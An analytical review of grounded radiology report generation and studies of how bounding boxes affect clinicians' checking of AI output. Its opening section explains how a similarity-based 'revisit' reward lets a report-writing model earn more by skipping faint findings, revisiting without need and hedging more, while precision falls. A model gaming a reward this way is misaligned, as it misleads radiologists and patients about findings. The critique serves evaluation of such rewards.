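Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, reward boxes that a model draws while reasoning about a report. When the model writes a hedged sentence, such as one saying that the heart "may" be enlarged, it can mark a region to look at again and then write a sentence about what it found there. Chen and colleagues call this a revisit. A fixed model, BiomedCLIP, measures the similarity s between the marked region b and the new sentence t. The reward for each revisit is

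s(b, t) − average of s(b′, t) over random boxes b′ of the same area,

and the model receives the average over all its revisits. If it makes none, the reward is zero.

The subtraction is a sensible precaution because any part of a chest X-ray resembles any sentence about the chest to some degree, and without the random boxes the model would get credit for that resemblance. Keeping the area equal also removes some of the advantage of large boxes. The check needs no reference box, so developers can use it on ordinary reports.

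However, the model chooses both the region and the sentence. A box around the heart with a sentence about the heart should match better than random boxes do, even if the sentence calls a normal heart enlarged. Small or faint findings earn less reward. Suppose revisiting the heart earns 0.12 and revisiting a possible nodule earns 0.02. Doing both gives an average of 0.07, so the model gets a higher reward if it skips the nodule. And if the model and BiomedCLIP both mistake a shadow for a nodule, the model is rewarded for the error.

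Not revisiting earns zero, so the model also has an incentive to revisit whenever doing so is likely to earn more, whether or not it was uncertain. By Chen and colleagues' count, 35.0% of the 3,858 test studies needed a revisit. Before reinforcement learning, the model revisited 25.5% of the studies and caught 25.6% of those that needed it, about what random choice would achieve. Afterwards, it revisited 51.6% and caught 64.3% of those that needed it. This implies that about 44% of the revisits were necessary, compared with the 35% expected by chance, but more than half were still unnecessary.

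Elsewhere the paper gives the revisit rate after training as 74.5% instead of 51.6%. At 74.5%, only about 30% of the revisits would have been necessary, which is worse than chance. The 51.6% rate fits better with Chen and colleagues' statement that precision improved.

They also trained a version without the revisit reward. The disease scores below use the 14 labels, and all figures are in per cent.

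| Training | ROUGE-L | Disease recall | Disease precision | Disease F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 21.36 | 32.34 | 17.25 | 13.55 |
| Other rewards only | 16.11 | 30.64 | 26.09 | 13.00 |
| Other rewards and the revisit reward | 32.67 | 32.39 | 18.03 | 13.96 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the revisit reward improves both the wording and the clinical content. They mention the higher recall and F1, but not that precision fell from 26.09% to 18.03%. The other rewards had made the reported diseases more reliable, and adding the revisit reward undid almost all of that gain. The fall in precision is the most important result in the table because the reward was meant to reduce invented findings, but each version was trained only once, so the fall could be due to chance. The experiment removed the whole reward, so it can't show whether subtracting the random boxes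 made a difference.

Other results don't show a clear gain in faithfulness either. GPT-4o rated the reasoning in 50 reports from each version from 1 to 5. The average score for agreement with the radiologist's report was 2.38 before reinforcement learning, 2.20 with the other rewards and 2.26 with the revisit reward added. These differences are within the margin of error.

The model also hedged more after training. Radiologists used "appears" about twice per thousand words. The model used it 4.3 times before reinforcement learning, 6.7 times after training with the other rewards, and 8.1 times with the revisit reward included. Its use of "suggestive of" also rose, from 2.2 to 2.8 and 4.7, compared with 0.5 for radiologists. In the training examples, a hedged sentence came just before each revisit, so rewarding revisits may also have encouraged hedging. Readers would then have less reason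 to take "appears" as a sign of real doubt.

In an example that Chen and colleagues present as a success, the model's reasoning includes a small mass beside the left lung that might be a tumour. The radiologist did not describe a mass. The model draws a box around the left lung, writes that the appearance there is not consistent with a tumour, and in the next sentence writes that lung cancer is a concern. The final report leaves the mass out. The box closely matches the reference box for the left lung, but it would do so whether or not there was a mass.

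## What boxes do for the person checking the report

A person will normally read the draft report before anyone acts on it. Bannur and colleagues hypothesized that grounding would help that person verify the text and understand the image. In the invented case, the box around the false nodule covers 0.64% of the image. If the right upper lung fills about 8%, as assumed earlier, the radiologist has to search only about a twelfth of that region. If the box contains only normal lung, the radiologist can delete the sentence about the nodule.

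The same box could also do harm. A reader in a hurry may take it as a sign that something on the image prompted the sentence, and so accept the nodule. The draft has boxes for the effusion and the heart but none for the broken rib, so a reader who goes from box to box may never look at the ribs. If the box for a true finding is in the wrong place, the reader may see nothing there and delete a correct sentence.

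### Wrong results with and without a box

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists the same wrong results with and without a box. Six radiologists read 90 frontal chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. Half of the X-rays showed a single lung cancer. The radiologists had no AI result in the first session. In the other three, each X-ray came with the word "Normal" or "Abnormal", supposedly from an AI program.

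In fact there was no program. One of the researchers had chosen the results and made 12 of them wrong, with "normal" for four patients with cancer and "abnormal" for eight without it. In the last session, every "abnormal" result came with a box around the suspicious area. The team also varied whether the radiologists believed the AI result would stay in the patient's record. One radiologist did not fully believe the cover story, so the analysis includes only the other five. The table gives their percentage error rates on the 12 X-rays with wrong results.

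| Wrong result | Radiologist's error | No AI | No box, result deleted | No box, result kept | Box, result kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Normal" despite a cancer | No follow-up | 2.7 | 26.7 | 33.0 | 20.7 |
| "Abnormal" without a cancer | Unnecessary follow-up | 51.4 | 80.5 | 86.0 | 80.5 |

The wrong results led the radiologists to make many more errors, with or without a box. The second row is closest to the false nodule. In that row, the error rate was slightly lower with a box (80.5% against 86.0%), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19) and amounts to about two of 40 decisions. The paper's list of key points still describes it as a decrease. On this evidence, the box did not clearly help the radiologists recognize false findings, nor did it make those findings more convincing.

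Those eight X-rays must have looked suspicious, because the radiologists asked for a CT about half the time without any AI result. A radiologist who looked inside the box may well have seen a shadow that could have been a cancer. If a generator invents a nodule where the lung looks normal, a box might make the error easier to spot, but this experiment did not test that.

In the first row, the drop from 33.0% to 20.7% was significant (p = 0.04), although these four X-rays had no box because only "abnormal" results came with one. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the X-rays without boxes. Another possible explanation is that the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read every X-ray three times. With five radiologists and four X-rays, the difference is two or three decisions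 out of 20.

Bannur and colleagues cite this study in support of their hypothesis about verification. When the AI result was right, the radiologists did correctly follow up more cancers with boxes than without, but they were checking a single word rather than a report. None of the X-rays had more than one lesion, so the study could not test whether a box draws attention away from a second finding on the same image.

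Older work on mammography gives some reason to worry about omissions. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study by Alberdi and colleagues of computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. When the software missed a cancer, readers who used it reported the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% for a separate group who read without it. Some readers apparently took the lack of a mark as a sign that nothing was there.

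### Faster agreement

An online experiment in 2022 had far more readers, with 220 US physicians. Three quarters were residents (doctors still in specialist training). Of the 220, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays, then received findings and a diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI program. The advice was simulated, correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw it with boxes on the X-ray, while others saw it with a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison. Radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation.

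| Advice | Right diagnosis, boxes (%) | Right diagnosis, example X-ray (%) | Seconds spent on the advice, boxes | Seconds spent on the advice, example X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8 | 85.3 | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Wrong | 23.6 | 26.1 | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Physicians did better with boxes when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong with or without boxes, and the small difference between the groups was not significant. The experiment had less power to detect a difference in these cases because only a quarter of the advice was wrong.

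The physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when it came with boxes, whether the advice was correct or wrong. They may have saved some of that time by checking less, so the faster agreement is not evidence that boxes make checking more efficient. Every physician received some kind of explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether boxes are better or worse than text alone.

One of the eight cases resembles the invented one. The patient had a rib fracture, and the wrong advice was to diagnose a lung nodule. Six of the 27 physicians who saw this advice with boxes gave the right diagnosis, compared with two of the 31 who saw it with an example X-ray instead. The difference could easily be chance. The fracture was hard to recognize even with correct advice and boxes, when only 64% of physicians got it right.

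Studies of other kinds of explanation have had mixed results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review that covers all kinds of explanation, counted 13 studies of their effect on performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In two studies, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained wrong advice. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of cancer staging, one type of explanation let radiologists catch errors by checking individual lesions, and their confidence fell when they found some. The explanation did not help them find errors in how the system combined the lesions into a stage. In a grounded report, a box might similarly help a radiologist spot a false nodule, but it would not help with a wrong conclusion drawn from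 true findings.

### Evidence from working systems

Boxes from a real detector can save time when there is much to search. In capsule endoscopy, a patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel, and a doctor reviews the video. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* reports that a program drew 365,959 boxes on 249 videos, and that 63.4% of the boxes did not mark a confirmed lesion. Even so, average reading time was 13.7 minutes with the program and 17.9 minutes without it. In 131 examinations for suspected bleeding, readers found 98.2% of the relevant lesions with the program and 82.8% without it.

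There is less time to save on a chest X-ray, because a radiologist may read a simple one in about ten seconds. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI reduced the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. The saving came entirely from X-rays on which the AI had found nothing, where the time fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. Where the AI had found something, reading took 18.4 seconds without AI and 18.6 with it. If grounded drafts had the same effect, radiologists would save time mainly on images without boxes, including those where the draft had missed the only abnormality.

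Results for complete drafts are more favourable. The same review cites a study in which AI-written preliminary reports cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and raised sensitivity for several findings. That study's corresponding author worked for the model's developer. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited the system's drafts produced reports with an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those who wrote their own. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025), radiologists documented more efficiently in the 11,980 studies they read with a draft. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (2026), three radiologists each read 50 MIMIC-CXR studies with and without AI assistance.

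These studies compare AI help with no AI help, so any benefit could come from the text alone. To isolate the effect of the boxes, researchers would have to give radiologists the same machine-written drafts with and without boxes. They would also have to count how many false sentences the radiologists delete, how many true ones they delete by mistake and how many omissions they fill in.

The simulated experiments can't replace such a study, partly because their boxes were more reliable than a generator's. Of the 49 boxes Bernstein and colleagues used, 41 (84%) were on X-rays that showed a cancer. On GR-Bench, the reference report confirmed the text of only about half of MAIRA-2's boxed sentences. Radiologists who worked with drafts like MAIRA-2's every day might learn to distrust the boxes, or might keep accepting them because checking takes time.

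### Readers who can judge the region and readers who can't

The user research that Bannur and colleagues cite suggests that radiologists and other doctors want boxes for different reasons. In *Multimodal Healthcare AI*, Yildirim, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed mock-ups of possible AI tools to five radiologists and eight clinicians from other specialties. The team recruited participants from its professional contacts. None of them used a working system, so their answers describe what they expected from one. Several of the researchers also worked on MAIRA-2.

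The radiologists saw a draft report with a short list of findings that they could display on the X-ray. They talked mainly about accuracy and speed. Most were willing to correct about one draft in ten, and a trainee was willing to correct three. When a single radiologist reviewed 20 MAIRA-2 reports, 14 needed at least one correction. The trainee would still search the whole image in the usual way, whatever the draft contained. A box saves little searching for a reader who does this, but such a reader is also less likely to overlook the broken rib.

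The radiologists also wanted to know how confident the system was in each finding. One of them would remove a doubtful finding if the system's confidence was only 56%. MAIRA-2's output does not include confidence scores.

All eight clinicians thought marked findings would be helpful, especially on CT. Most had no training in reading CT scans, and they had to scroll to the right slice by hand. One said of a bleeding area and an inflamed area on a brain scan that "they look similar to me". Another said small pneumothoraces are hard to see on an X-ray. But the mock-up marked findings from a radiology report, not from an unchecked draft. The clinicians wanted help seeing what a radiologist had already found, which is closer to phrase grounding than to verification.

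Bannur and colleagues summarize this research more broadly, writing that radiologists, too, can have difficulty locating a finding from its description when it is small or overlaps other structures, or when the imaging is complex or outside their specialty. In the account by Yildirim and colleagues, clinicians raised small findings and complex scans in connection with marked images, whereas radiologists mentioned unfamiliar scans as a reason to want a draft report. The strongest support for verification in that account concerns another tool, a summary of the patient's earlier imaging. Most participants thought that links to the reports and marks on the images would help them check the summary.

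The ability to judge a region matters most when the AI is wrong. In the online experiment, physicians rated how useful each piece of advice was, from −4 to 4. Radiologists rated wrong advice 1.23 points lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.39 points lower. Boxes on correct advice helped these other physicians only when the advice was stated with high confidence. A confident tone may therefore influence them more than what they can see inside the box.

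Experience also seems to matter among people who read scans. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) compared readers with and without AI. Inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on their own and all of them with AI, but the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. That fall was not statistically significant, but we would expect it if they accepted some false findings they could not rule out themselves. Very experienced readers found about as many aneurysms with AI as without it.

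Bannur and colleagues also name patients as possible users of grounded reports, but they did not test this. A patient who looks inside the box around the false nodule will see ribs and blood vessels crossing the lung and won't know that this is normal. The box could help the patient follow a report that a radiologist has already checked, but in an unchecked draft it could just as easily convince the patient that the nodule is real.
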